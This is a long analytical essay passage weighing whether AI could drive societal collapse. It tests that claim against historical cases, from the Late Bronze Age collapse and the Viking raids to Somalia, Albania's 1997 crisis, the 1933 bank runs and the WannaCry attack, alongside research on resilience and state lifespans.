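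The use of AI in public services could strengthen or weaken legitimacy. If a benefits office uses AI to answer people the same day, correctly and with reasons, they see evidence that the government is keeping its side of the bargain. They see evidence of the opposite if the office is overwhelmed by AI-written requests or uses AI to reject claims without explanation. On Blanton and colleagues' account, such evidence matters most in countries that depend on ordinary taxpayers, which include most rich democracies.

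### Disliking AI and disobeying the government

Most Americans are worried about AI. AP-NORC (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These answers don't show that people are ready to disobey anyone. Someone who wants the government to slow AI down is asking it to use its authority. Dislike of AI would threaten legitimacy if people came to think the government served AI companies at the public's expense, or if the government used AI to make decisions people couldn't challenge.

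Distrust of government is more relevant, but people can distrust a government and still obey it. When pollsters first asked in 1958, about three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that only 17% did. This fall alone would roughly triple the stress index. Yet the US tax agency has estimated for the past two decades that Americans pay, voluntarily and on time, about 83 to 85% of the tax they owe, and this share shows no sign of collapsing.

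That record is less reassuring than it looks, because employers deduct most of the tax before workers can decide whether to pay it. The agency estimates that people fail to report about 1% of their wages, but more than half of the income that nobody else reports to the government. A fall in compliance among people who work out their own tax would therefore be a better early warning than any poll about AI, as would a rise in the number of officials who ignore court orders. If officials stop obeying because they expect other officials to stop, a government can be left with nobody to carry out its decisions.

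## Historical cases of small groups overcoming large ones

Armed groups have often taken advantage when a government's own soldiers and officials had stopped obeying it. In the case predicted for AI, which has fewer historical precedents, small groups become strong enough to help cause this breakdown of authority.

A good historical analogue would be a change that weakened coordination across a large society and strengthened small actors, with both effects contributing to a loss of complexity. Causation is hard to establish because a failing state attracts raiders whatever made it fail. It helps to know whether the small groups grew stronger before the state began to fail, and whether other states faced the same groups and survived.

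### Javelins against chariots

Between about 1220 and 1170 BCE, the palace kingdoms of Greece fell, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey disappeared, and Egypt and Assyria began to lose their power abroad. People in mainland Greece stopped writing. *The Late Bronze Age Collapse, A Very Brief Introduction* (Devereaux, 2026) describes the collapse as more severe than the fall of the western Roman Empire.

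The historian Robert Drews's explanation of the Bronze Age collapse closely resembles premise 2. According to a review of his 1993 book, *The end of the Bronze Age* (1994), Drews argues that kings relied on chariots carrying archers, and that raiders on foot worked out how to beat them. Chariots were expensive. By one estimate, each team needed 8 to 10 acres of good grain land, so the 3,500 chariots the Hittites brought to the battle of Kadesh would have needed roughly 30,000 acres.

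A foot soldier with javelins and a long sword needed far less than a chariot crew. He could throw javelins while running, which made him hard for an archer to hit, and a chariot was useless once a horse was down. According to a second review, also called *The End of the Bronze Age*, Drews thinks the raiders learned this because many had been hired soldiers in the kings' own armies. The kings had no large infantry of their own to send against them.

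Drews admits that some of this is guesswork, since no surviving text describes raiders beating chariots in this way. The Egyptian evidence fits his theory poorly. In 1208 BCE, Egypt defeated a Libyan army that included many of these foreign foot soldiers and counted some 10,000 enemy dead. Drews suggests that this battle drew attention to the new way of fighting, but it's hard to see why such a disaster would have encouraged anyone. Egypt beat the raiders again about 30 years later.

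Chariots also remained in use for centuries. In 853 BCE an Assyrian king invaded Syria with 2,002 chariots and met an enemy with 3,900. Chariots disappeared from Greece, but perhaps only because nobody could afford them once the palaces were gone.

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe suggested that iron shifted power towards ordinary people. The dates don't fit, because only about 3% of the metal weapons counted from the twelfth century BCE were iron. Erb-Satullo (2019) reports that archaeologists now see the spread of iron as a result of the upheaval rather than its cause.

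There may also be less destruction to explain than Drews thought. Millek (2023), in *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, checked 153 sites that scholars had listed as destroyed around 1200 BCE and rejected 94 of them because the destruction had happened at another time or had never happened. Drews had included a site in Turkey that burned in the eighteenth century BCE, more than 500 years too early. But the Greek palaces did fall, and that still needs explaining.

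### Drought, revolt and lost trade

The best-dated alternative explanation for the Hittite collapse is drought. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) measured the rings of juniper trees, which are narrower in dry years, from Gordion, about 230 km west of the Hittite capital, Hattusa. The years from 1198 to 1196 BCE, give or take three years, were all among the driest 6.25% in a record of about 700 years. Farmers in the region stored enough food to survive one bad harvest, but three in a row would probably have exhausted their stores and left the government with little grain to tax.

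A coincidence is quite possible, however. The record contains three droughts this long and severe, so a fifty-year period chosen at random has roughly a one in five chance of including one. The Hittite kingdom had survived the first of them, in 1494–1492 BCE. A drought might have brought down an already weak state, but probably wouldn't have been enough by itself.

Drews doubts that hunger caused the collapse in Greece. Palace accounts from Pylos show that women and children were receiving about 128% of the calories they needed shortly before the palace fell. This is good evidence about the people the palace fed, but not about the farmers who supplied the food.

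Those farmers may have rebelled. Devereaux thinks the Greek palaces probably fell to internal strains, such as an oppressed peasantry. Kings in the region claimed to keep the gods friendly and the rain falling, so repeated crop failures would have damaged their legitimacy just as they ran short of food for soldiers and officials. The kings also needed imported tin and copper for bronze weapons, so the fall of one kingdom could weaken its trading partners.

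Most specialists now combine these causes. In Devereaux's account, years of war used up the kingdoms' reserves, drought caused the weakest to collapse, and palace warriors who had lost their employers may have turned to raiding. In that case, the collapse helped create the raiders, even if they then made it worse.

Evidence from Hattusa supports this order of events. Manning and colleagues report that the royal administration left before the city burned, whereas scholars had long believed that attackers destroyed it. Late Bronze Age societies therefore lost a great deal of complexity, but there is only weak evidence that stronger small groups started the loss.

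### Vikings and the Frankish kings

The Vikings had a clearer technological advantage. Their ships could travel far up shallow rivers, so raiders could rob a monastery and leave before a king could assemble an army. In the traditional account, the Frankish kings who inherited Charlemagne's empire could not protect people, so local lords built castles, took charge of defence and eventually ruled almost independently.

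Viking raiders embarrassed the Frankish kings. *The Frankish Tribute Payments to the Vikings and their Consequences* (Coupland, 1999) describes how Charles the Bald, ruler of the western part of the empire, paid a fleet 7,000 pounds of silver to leave in 845 after his army had fled. He paid two more tributes on behalf of the kingdom, 4,000 pounds in 866 and 5,000 in 877.

But Charles's administration coped rather well with these payments. In 866 the total charge on an unfree peasant holding was about the price of a piglet. In 877 officials moved more of the burden onto landowners and raised 1,000 pounds more than in 866, from a smaller area. Charles had increased the silver content of his coins in 864, whereas Roman emperors under pressure had reduced theirs. The fleets left after each payment, and there is no sign that any of them came back. Coupland rejects an older theory that the tributes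 helped the nobles break away from the king, calling it "without foundation".

Charles's most serious problem was that he couldn't rely on his nobles to fight. Many had defected to his brother, Louis the German, in 858, and some had still not returned when a new Viking fleet arrived the next year. So he hired this fleet to attack another group of Vikings on the Seine. The price rose from 3,000 to 5,000 pounds while he was collecting the money, presumably because more Vikings had joined.

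Royal family quarrels gave the Vikings several such openings. Charles and his brothers had fought a civil war and divided the empire in 843, two years before the first tribute (UEN Pressbooks, *Carolingian Collapse*). Another succession dispute helped draw a large Viking army back from England in 879 (MacLean, 1998, *Charles the Fat and the Viking Great Army*). That army besieged Paris in 885. In 887, nobles in the east abandoned Charles the Fat, the last emperor to rule all the Frankish kingdoms. He had no legitimate son, and the kingdoms separated for good.

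England faced many of the same raiders but became more united. Vikings captured York in 866, while two rival kings were fighting over Northumbria, and soon conquered East Anglia as well. But Alfred of Wessex and his children built a network of fortified towns, and by 927 his grandson Æthelstan ruled a single English kingdom. The raids had removed Wessex's rivals and given people a reason to accept a stronger government.

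The Franks could build defences too. *Charles the Bald and the small free farmers, 862-869* (Gillmor, 1996) describes a fortified bridge that Charles ordered on the Seine in 862, using the labour of free farmers too poor to serve in his army. *Pont-de-l'Arche or Pitres* (Dearden and Clark, 1990) adds that the Vikings left the river in 866. That year's tribute probably explains their departure better than the bridge does, since they had just defeated the king's troops.

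Some historians now doubt that private castles began as a defence against the Vikings. *The Edict of Pîtres, Carolingian Defence against the Vikings* (2020) finds "serious problems" with the sources for that story. *Who Controlled Fortress Building in Early Medieval Europe* (2026) argues that research on fortresses has wrongly described royal power as collapsing, especially in the eastern kingdom.

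Dynastic division therefore seems to explain most of the empire's break-up, but the Vikings affected who gained from it. Odo, the count who had defended Paris against them, became king of the western Franks in 888 although he was not from Charlemagne's family. In 911 a later king gave the Viking leader Rollo land around Rouen that became the duchy of Normandy. The lords who gained power were already large landowners, so authority passed from one large organisation to several smaller ones that also collected dues and held courts.

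### Printing and the English Civil War

Samuel Hammond compares AI to the printing press. In his Foundation for American Innovation essay, he acknowledges that printing was about two centuries old when the English Civil War began in 1642, but argues that the number of books was only then starting to grow rapidly. Cheap printing helped Puritans and other religious dissenters find people who agreed with them and organise against the Church, while Parliament challenged the king. The result was civil war and the execution of Charles I in 1649.

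English press controls broke down in 1641, when Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court that had enforced them. As a result, English printers published about 4,000 titles in 1642, up from fewer than 1,000 in 1640. Most were short and cheap, and many attacked bishops, the king's advisers or Parliament. Hammond dates the near-collapse of press controls to 1643, but that was the year Parliament tried to bring licensing back.

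However, this surge came too late to have started the political crisis, though it may well have made compromise harder. Scots rebelled after Charles I imposed a new prayer book on them in 1637. He couldn't afford to fight them, so in 1640 he had to call a Parliament, which then dismantled many of his powers. He lost control of the press largely because he had already lost control of politics. Printing did have some influence earlier, as the Scottish rebels sent pamphlets into England to win support.

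Small groups did become more influential. The Levellers, who wanted a wider vote and religious toleration, used printed petitions to organise supporters in London and in Parliament's army. But when soldiers sympathetic to them mutinied in 1649, the generals, who still had most of the army behind them, suppressed the mutiny within days and had three of the men shot.

The state that emerged was also stronger. To pay for the war, Parliament introduced regular taxes on property and an excise, a tax on goods such as beer. The monarchy, restored in 1660, kept the excise. By the early eighteenth century the government collected a far larger share of the nation's income than Charles I ever had, and it could borrow much more easily. Printing helped with this too, because officials could send the same order or form to every county.

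The Dutch Republic printed more books per person than England and had weaker censorship, yet it remained one of the richest and best-organised states in Europe.

The war still killed perhaps 4% of England's people, many of them through disease. Hammond's analogy works quite well as a warning of upheaval, but it gives little support to his forecast of a fragmented society.

### Somalia without a government

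Somalia is the clearest example of armed groups remaining powerful after a state collapses. During the Cold War the Soviet Union, and later the United States, supplied Siad Barre's government with money and weapons. As that support ended in the late 1980s, he could no longer buy loyalty, and clan-based armed groups drove him out in 1991. These groups were formidable even against much richer opponents. In October 1993, militiamen in Mogadishu shot down two American helicopters with rocket-propelled grenades. Eighteen US soldiers died in the battle, and the United States withdrew its troops within six months.

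Much organisation continued in Somalia without a government. Clan elders settled disputes under customary law, in which a killer's relatives may owe compensation to the victim's. Traders exported livestock, money-transfer companies handled payments from Somalis abroad, and people kept using the Somali shilling although no central bank backed it.

Some economists think Somalis were better off after the state collapsed. *Better off stateless* (Leeson 2007) compares 18 measures of living standards from the last years of Barre's rule with figures from the early 2000s, and finds that nearly all had improved. Leeson argues that the old government had been so predatory that it did more harm than good. *Somalia after state collapse* (Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh) compares Somalia with other African countries, and finds that its economic performance had improved relative to theirs. This comparison is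 better because child deaths were falling and telephones were spreading across most of the continent anyway.

There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. Leeson's "before" period includes the late 1980s, when Barre's forces bombed the city of Hargeisa, so almost any peaceful year would look better by comparison. His "after" period leaves out the famine of 1991–92, which killed 200,000 people or more. The averages also include Somaliland, in the north-west, which declared independence in 1991 and built its own government, so improvements there don't show that people can do without one.

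The data are poor. In *Somalia after state collapse*, Powell and colleagues ask readers to treat all of them with "extreme caution". A country without a government has no statistics office, and researchers can't easily count people where militias are fighting.

In 2011 drought caused another famine in Somalia, killing about 260,000 people. Many of them lived in areas held by al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group that had expelled aid agencies. Drought also hit neighbouring Kenya and Ethiopia, but far fewer people died there.

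The Somali case partly fits the test. Coordination across the country broke down, small armed groups defeated a national army, and the state disappeared. But coordination within clans and trading networks survived, so many people kept the connections they depended on most. The militias also benefited mainly from the government's loss of foreign support, not from a new technology that the army lacked.

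### Albania's looted armouries

In Albania in 1997, a sudden loss of trust and a sudden increase in the power of small groups came within weeks of each other. About two-thirds of Albanians had invested in pyramid schemes, which paid earlier investors with money from later ones. Late in 1996, one scheme offered to triple people's money in three months. To keep that promise from new deposits alone, its deposits would have had to triple every three months, growing 81-fold in a year. If it had begun with 2% of the country's savings, it would have needed more than all of them within a year.

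When the schemes failed, people blamed the government, which had let them operate and seemed to have close links with some of them. Protests turned into an armed revolt. In March 1997 the government lost control of most of the south as soldiers and police deserted. Crowds then looted more than half a million weapons from the army's stores, about one for every six people in the country. Around 2,000 people died in the violence that year.

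People looted most of the weapons after soldiers had stopped guarding them, so weak coordination came first and made small groups stronger. Once civilians and gangs had the guns, restoring order was much harder.

Albania's recovery still took only months. Politicians from both main parties formed a joint government in March 1997, and in April Italy led a force of about 7,000 foreign troops into the country to protect aid deliveries. Albanians elected a new parliament that summer. The economy shrank that year but grew strongly the next. Some of the weapons went to rebels in neighbouring Kosovo, so the breakdown contributed to a war after the Albanian state had begun to recover.

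Albania was small, close to rich countries and surrounded by states that still functioned. If AI caused similar breakdowns in many countries at once, perhaps no country would have troops to spare.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Did large-scale coordination weaken? | Did small actors grow stronger? | Was there a loss of complexity? | Evidence that these changes caused the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
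| Late Bronze Age | Yes, probably through war and drought | Possibly | Severe in Greece and Anatolia | Weak, because raiding may have been a result |
| Carolingian Empire | Yes, mainly through dynastic division | Yes | Gradual and partial | Good for division, weaker for the raids |
| English Civil War | Yes, for some years | Yes | None that lasted | Not applicable |
| Somalia | Yes, at the national level | Yes, relative to the army | The state, but much less of trade and customary law | Good for the fall of the state |
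| Albania | Yes, for some months | Yes | Brief | Strong |

Albania has the clearest chain of cause and effect, but the loss there was brief. The loss was greatest in the Late Bronze Age, though its cause is the least certain. A severe, lasting loss with a clear cause would be much stronger evidence for the argument about AI.

### The shocks nobody remembers

People tend to choose examples like these because something dramatic happened. Suppose a new weapon reaches 100 states and five of them collapse. If historians write about all five collapses but only five of the 95 survivors, a reader might conclude that the weapon destroys half the states it reaches, when the true figure is one in 20.

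Dynamite gave individuals far more destructive power than gunpowder had, but no state fell to the bombers who used it. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and over the next few decades revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with bombs and attacked theatres, cafés and the French parliament. Governments responded with new police units, laws on explosives and some international cooperation.

In archaeology the bias is partly physical. Devereaux points out that fire helps clay tablets survive by baking them, and that an abandoned city is easier to excavate because nobody has built a modern one on top of it. Scholars who expect a catastrophe may also see one in ambiguous evidence. Some of the destructions that Millek rejected had been inferred from weak evidence, such as ash from a workshop.

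The bias can also run the other way, because historians may not know about societies that collapsed so completely that they left no records. But this is unlikely to hide many recent cases, and very few societies have collapsed in Tainter's sense in the last few centuries, even though many new weapons were developed in that time.

### When the technology also helps officials

Javelins, longships and looted rifles did not help governments collect taxes or hear court cases. AI might help with both, as well as helping attackers. Printing is a partial exception among the historical examples, because it made laws and forms easier to distribute, and the English state grew stronger after the Civil War.

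Writing is a better precedent for a technology that helps officials. Leon-Ablan (2024) studied 32 political communities in Mesopotamia between 3500 and 2900 BCE. Those that developed writing constructed more and larger government buildings, and were more likely to have several levels of officials. Some of the influence could run the other way, since growing bureaucracies may have had more need to write things down. But the pattern resembles the growth of the US bureaucracy in the age of railways and telegraphs.

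The Greek experience shows a limit to this benefit. Palace officials had used writing mainly to keep accounts, and the script disappeared when the palaces fell. A government that relied on AI might similarly lose much of its ability to administer if it could no longer pay for the computers or the staff who ran them. Unlike the Greek script, which few people outside the palaces could write, AI is also available to private groups, and Hammond expects the residents of his enclaves to administer themselves with it.

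The timing will probably differ too. Charles the Bald ordered his fortified bridge 17 years after he paid his first tribute. In 2026, attackers were misusing the hacking tool ARTEX within weeks of its release, so defenders have much less time to respond. But defenders can also act faster, because a software company can send an update to millions of customers in a day, while a stone bridge takes years to build and protects only one river.

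## How societies adapt to breakdown

Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and keep or regain essential functions. A quick defence can stop a breakdown before it spreads, and people can adapt after a government has fallen by finding new rulers, crops or trading partners. According to Premise 4, a breakdown caused by AI would happen too fast for either to work.

### Doubts about famous collapses

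Some scholars think their colleagues have identified too many collapses. The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited *Questioning Collapse* (2009) largely as a reply to Jared Diamond's bestseller *Collapse* (2005), which described societies that ruined themselves by damaging their environment. McAnany and Yoffee argue that complete collapses are rare and that people usually survive by changing how they live. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages, for instance, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out against Spain until 1697, about eight centuries after the supposed Maya collapse.

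Easter Island was one of Diamond's main examples. In his account, the islanders cut down their trees, and hunger and war then killed most of them before Europeans arrived in 1722. *Questioning Collapse* instead attributes the population loss to diseases and slave raids after 1722. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) later studied the genomes of 15 islanders and found no sign of a population crash in the seventeenth century.

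In *Collapse, environment, and society* (2012), the geographer Karl Butzer compared five Old World cases and concluded that collapse has several causes and is rarely abrupt. He thought alarmist writers paid too much attention to triggers such as drought and too little to how people responded. *Demystifying Collapse* (2020), by the historian John Haldon and others, argues that the word "collapse" often just dramatises the past and hides the decisions people made. Haldon studies Byzantium, which lost roughly three-quarters of its revenue to the Arab conquests of the seventh century but survived. He thinks it survived partly because its leading families got their jobs and status from the emperor, so they had little to gain by deserting him.

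Researchers can also mistake a coincidence for a cause when their dates are imprecise. *Bucking the trend* (Plunkett and Swindles, 2022) used volcanic ash layers of known date to match environmental changes with historical events at a remote upland site in the north of Ireland. People kept living there through the climate swings of the past thousand years, although one might expect them to abandon such a marginal place.

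These critics show that people and languages often outlast governments, which is compatible with Tainter's account. He defines collapse as a loss of offices, trades and controls, and a society can lose most of those while its language survives. The southern Maya lowlands lost dozens of royal courts and most of their people, even though Maya kingdoms continued elsewhere.

Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) go further in *Navigating polycrisis* and suggest that some collapses may be powerful adaptations. This makes sense when people abandon a government that takes more from them than it provides. But if every outcome short of extinction counts as adapting, premise 4 becomes false by definition, even if people lose their hospitals and courts for a century.

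### After 1177 BCE

The archaeologist Eric Cline uses 1177 BCE as a convenient date for the Late Bronze Age collapse. In *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), he compares how the region's societies fared over the next four centuries. They had faced many of the same troubles, including war, drought and lost trade, but ended up in very different positions. The table runs roughly from those that did best to those that did worst.

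| Society | What its people lost | What they kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenician cities | Old customers and overlords | Sea trade, which they extended across the Mediterranean |
| Cyprus | Several towns | Metalworking, including an early skill with iron |
| Assyria and Babylonia | Territory and, for a time, much of their power | Kings, writing and officials |
| Egypt | Its empire abroad and later its unity | Kings, writing and temples |
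| Mainland Greece | Palaces, officials and writing | Language, farming and some of its gods |
| Hittite kingdom | Its capital and central government | Small successor kingdoms such as Carchemish |

Large rivers probably helped Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia through the drought. The Phoenicians benefited because the destruction of the port of Ugarit removed a competitor and because the great kings were no longer strong enough to control them.

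An explanation of why some societies survived has to identify something one could have observed beforehand, such as how much food a kingdom stored or how many trading partners it had. Calling the survivors resilient in hindsight doesn't explain their survival if "resilient" only means that they survived.

Recovery can be slow. Greeks went without writing for about four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. They could do this only because a neighbour had kept the skill, and such a neighbour would be less likely to exist if societies failed all over the world.

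### Do repeated shocks make people stronger?

In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites to track population changes over 30,000 years in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics. A period with more dated remains probably had more people, so the number of dates is a rough index of population. They counted a downturn when the index fell well below the growth they expected, and found 154 downturns.

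To score recovery, let *L* be how far the index fell from its starting level to its lowest point, and *R* how far it still was from the starting level at the end. The score is

2*L* / (*L* + *R*) − 1

If the index falls from 100 to 60 and then climbs back to 90, *L* is 40, *R* is 10 and the score is 0.6. A full recovery scores 1 and no recovery scores 0. The median score was 0.64, which means people typically regained nearly four-fifths of what they had lost. Only about a third of the downturns cut the index by more than half.

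Populations that had downturns more often withstood them better and recovered more fully. Frequency accounted for about 46% of the variation in how well they withstood a downturn and 29% of the variation in recovery. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups. Riris and colleagues suggest that survivors learned from each crisis and passed on what they knew, but did not test this.

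The apparent benefit of frequent shocks is uncertain for several reasons. The sample leaves out regions where earlier researchers had found no downturns, and 65 of the 154 downturns have no clear cause. Frequency is also measured oddly, by dividing a downturn's place in its region's sequence by the downturn's own length. A region's fourth downturn scores 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 400. Short downturns score as frequent almost automatically, and they have less time to become deep, so some of the apparent benefit may come from this calculation.

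In at least one region, repeated crises seem to have made societies less able to recover. The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States had crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE. *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) reports that recovery was slower after each one. Many kinds of systems recover more slowly as they approach a sudden change, a pattern researchers call critical slowing down.

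Repeated AI-assisted cyberattacks could make a hospital safer if its staff have time between attacks to replace old software. But if repairs use up the money for replacing it, the next attack will do more damage. So how long an organisation takes to recover may be a more useful warning sign than how many attacks it suffers.

### Do states become fragile with age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied how long premodern states lasted, using a method that medical researchers use to study the risk of death. In two databases, one with 324 states and the other with 291, the yearly risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off.

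Scheffer and colleagues found that young states had better odds of lasting than old ones. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that age had no effect on the risk of ending. If that risk were always 0.5% a year, for example, a state would have a 78% chance of lasting another 50 years whether it was 20 years old or 200.

The levelling off could happen even if old states keep getting weaker. Suppose every state becomes more fragile each year, but some start out much sturdier than others. After two centuries most of the weak ones have gone, so the average risk among the survivors may stay flat even as each one deteriorates.

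The larger database came from an early version of Luke Kemp's index of state lifespans. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the current version, which covers more than 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021. Kemp took the dates from existing databases, an encyclopedia of empires and specialist histories. He included only states with central institutions that took resources by force and imposed rules on the people of a particular territory. He left out city-states and 30 other societies whose dates or statehood were too uncertain, including the Maya.

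Kemp warns that an end date can mark anything from the collapse of government, economy and society to a change of dynasty. The Roman Republic's change into an empire, for example, can count as an end. Scheffer and colleagues could therefore have found the same curve even if coups, but not true collapses, become more likely as a dynasty ages. Their result is better evidence about how long regimes last than about how often complex societies collapse.

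Researchers suggest several possible reasons why societies become more vulnerable with age, including environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity, but their data can't show which is right. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on conditions inside a society. If he is right, the same AI could cause one state to collapse and have little effect on another.

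### Crises with no typical outcome

Researchers at Seshat, a large database of past societies, have compiled a set of 168 crises, from prehistoric to industrial times. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences of these crises, including wars, epidemics and constitutional reforms. The consequences varied widely and were not correlated with one another, so the researchers concluded that there was no typical crisis.

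A civilizational collapse requires many things to go wrong together, so its likelihood depends on how strongly they are linked. Suppose, for illustration, that civil war, epidemic, state failure and population loss each follow 40% of crises. All four would follow 40% of crises if they always occurred together, but fewer than 3% if they were independent.

Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) report that the vast majority of the crises in their database led to massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or complete collapse. Only a few societies got through with fairly mild consequences, though some of those later became more stable and prosperous than they had ever been. These findings probably make the outlook seem worse than it is, because the database only includes societies that were already in crisis. A society whose government dealt with a problem early might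 have avoided a crisis and so been left out.

Some societies escaped the worst partly by sending some of their people abroad. Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna research institute where several of the team work, gives Rome and England as examples. Emigration eased pressure at home and left more room for reform. Threats from outside also gave elites a reason to keep the population loyal. If AI put people out of work in most countries at once, emigration would not help much, because there would be few jobs to go to.

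### Kemp's case against concentrated power

Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) argues that societies become fragile when too few people hold too much power. He calls a large society built on domination a Goliath. Goliaths could form where resources such as stored grain were easy to seize, rulers could keep the best weapons for themselves, and people couldn't easily leave.

Wealth then buys political power, which brings in more wealth. Corruption spreads, elites fight over the top positions, and ordinary people get poorer. Kemp described such societies as "hollowed out" in an April 2026 talk, according to Stanford University's report *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*. Eventually a drought, disease or invasion they could once have survived brings them down. Kemp thinks more equal and democratic societies last longer because more people have a say in decisions and a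 reason to help in a crisis.

Kemp also argues that collapse often freed people from taxes, forced labour or slavery. By one calculation that Resilience cites, wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. One of Kemp's publishers, Penguin, calls past collapses "usually a blessing for most of the population". Another, Penguin Random House, says only that collapse often turned out better for the general population than for the richest 1%, which could be true even if both groups lost a lot.

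Kemp cites skeletons that suggest people grew taller after some empires fell, but lower taxes may not be the reason. Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019) found that health in the Roman Empire worsened as the population grew, even though diets improved. They blame diseases that spread through crowded towns and long-distance trade. Survivors of the empire's fall may have been healthier because they had fewer neighbours, even if they also had worse houses and fewer goods.

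### What Kemp's thesis means for premise 2

Premise 2 concerns the threat from small actors, but Kemp blames concentrated power. In his account, rulers who monopolise weapons can dominate people more easily. By that reasoning, AI that anyone could download might make a society harder to dominate, and AI controlled by a few companies or governments would be more worrying. Kulveit and colleagues are also more worried about AI controlled by a few.

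Kemp still thinks AI could contribute to a collapse. He told the Stanford audience that without stronger checks, innovations like AI are more likely to accelerate problems than solve them. He wants citizen juries, briefed by experts, to have a say in decisions that private companies now make. He also expects a modern collapse to be far worse than past ones, because people now depend on one connected economy and governments have nuclear weapons. AI could therefore lead to collapse by increasing inequality, even if premise 2 were false.

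The evidence that inclusive states last longer is mixed. The anthropologist Peter Peregrine found that ancient societies with more political participation coped better with disasters. But the well-run states that Blanton and colleagues studied barely outlasted the authoritarian ones and tended to collapse more severely.

Inequality may also be the wrong thing to measure. Philea (2023), an association of European foundations, published an article arguing from the Seshat crisis data that inequality is a reliable sign of trouble but not its cause. The article instead attributes the trouble to popular distress and elite competition, two parts of the political stress index. The difference could matter a lot for predicting AI's effects. If a few owners became enormously rich while everybody else's income also rose, fragility would grow according to Kemp's theory, but might not according to the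 article's.

The economist Paul Seabright, in Dublin Review of Books' *Messy versus Tidy* (2026), accuses Kemp of contradicting himself and of ignoring a lot of evidence that humans are naturally violent. He finds it hard to believe that people who hated using violence built states through it. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) praises the history but argues that Kemp exaggerates the harm inequality does, and that past collapses may be a poor guide to the future. Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at 20% to 50%.

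Kemp's solutions get the least praise. The Irish Times review *Goliath's Curse* (2025) finds them too vague to inspire much confidence. He does make one fairly specific proposal, for more bodies like the Irish citizens' assembly on abortion, which helped a divided country settle a question that its politicians had avoided for decades. Such assemblies might help people adapt to AI, but they take months to organise and still need a government to carry out their recommendations.

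### Building resilience to AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for adapting to AI instead of restricting it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations must reorganise their work before they can use it well. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the building so that each machine could have its own motor.

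Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such limits would be hard to enforce as more people learn to build capable models. The limits would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so one company's mistake could affect all its customers.

Another weakness of safeguards inside a model is that a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A fraudulent email and an honest marketing email may look the same while someone is writing them. Email filters and banks have more information about the sender, the link and the payment, so they are better placed to stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to help defenders, collect incident reports and strengthen institutions that AI might damage.

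Samuel Hammond agrees that institutions change slowly but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI safely won't replace its doctors overnight, but it will also take years to start using AI to defend itself. Slow adoption is reassuring only if attackers also adopt AI slowly, which they did not do in 2026.

The cyberattacks of 2026 also support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those the NCSC saw. Resilience seems to work for organisations that have it, but getting it to the rest in time is harder. Restrictions might help by delaying attackers' access to the best models. Hammond, too, wants defensive AI to develop faster, so he disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor more about how much time there is than about what to do.

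### Months or decades

Most of the historical evidence is about adaptation far slower than AI would require. The median downturn that Riris and colleagues found lasted 98 years. If Hammond's forecast is even roughly right, a government would have to adapt to AI within one or two decades.

Institutions can adapt quickly. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, many of them because savers rushed to withdraw their money before others did. President Roosevelt closed every bank on 6 March 1933. Congress passed an emergency law three days later, and banks that officials judged sound began reopening on 13 March. By the end of the month, people had returned about two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn during the panic. Federal deposit insurance began on 1 January 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year.

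The insurance worked so well because it removed the reason for a run. A saver whose money is safe doesn't need to guess what other savers will do. But the government let banks fail for three years before it acted, and it could then act quickly only because people still believed its promises. If AI had already weakened that trust, as premise 1 suggests it might, the same law could have achieved much less.

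Britain's National Health Service (NHS) failed to adapt in time in 2017, even with a warning. On 14 March Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. On 12 May, 59 days later, a malicious program called WannaCry used that flaw to lock computers around the world. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. By early 2018, inspectors had tested 200 trusts against a government-backed security standard, and all of them had failed.

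A lone security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, largely stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack the day it began by registering a web address he found in its code. Individuals and small groups can rescue institutions as well as attack them, but defenders can't count on attackers leaving such an easy way to stop an attack.

In the banking crisis, one law protected millions of savers without their having to do anything. The NHS, however, needed hundreds of trusts to update their own machines, and a single neglected computer could let the program in. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for threats that thousands of separate organisations each have to deal with. Automatic updates leave organisations with less to do about some of these threats, though a hospital still has to test any update that could stop a scanner from working.

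## Would local failures become a civilizational collapse?

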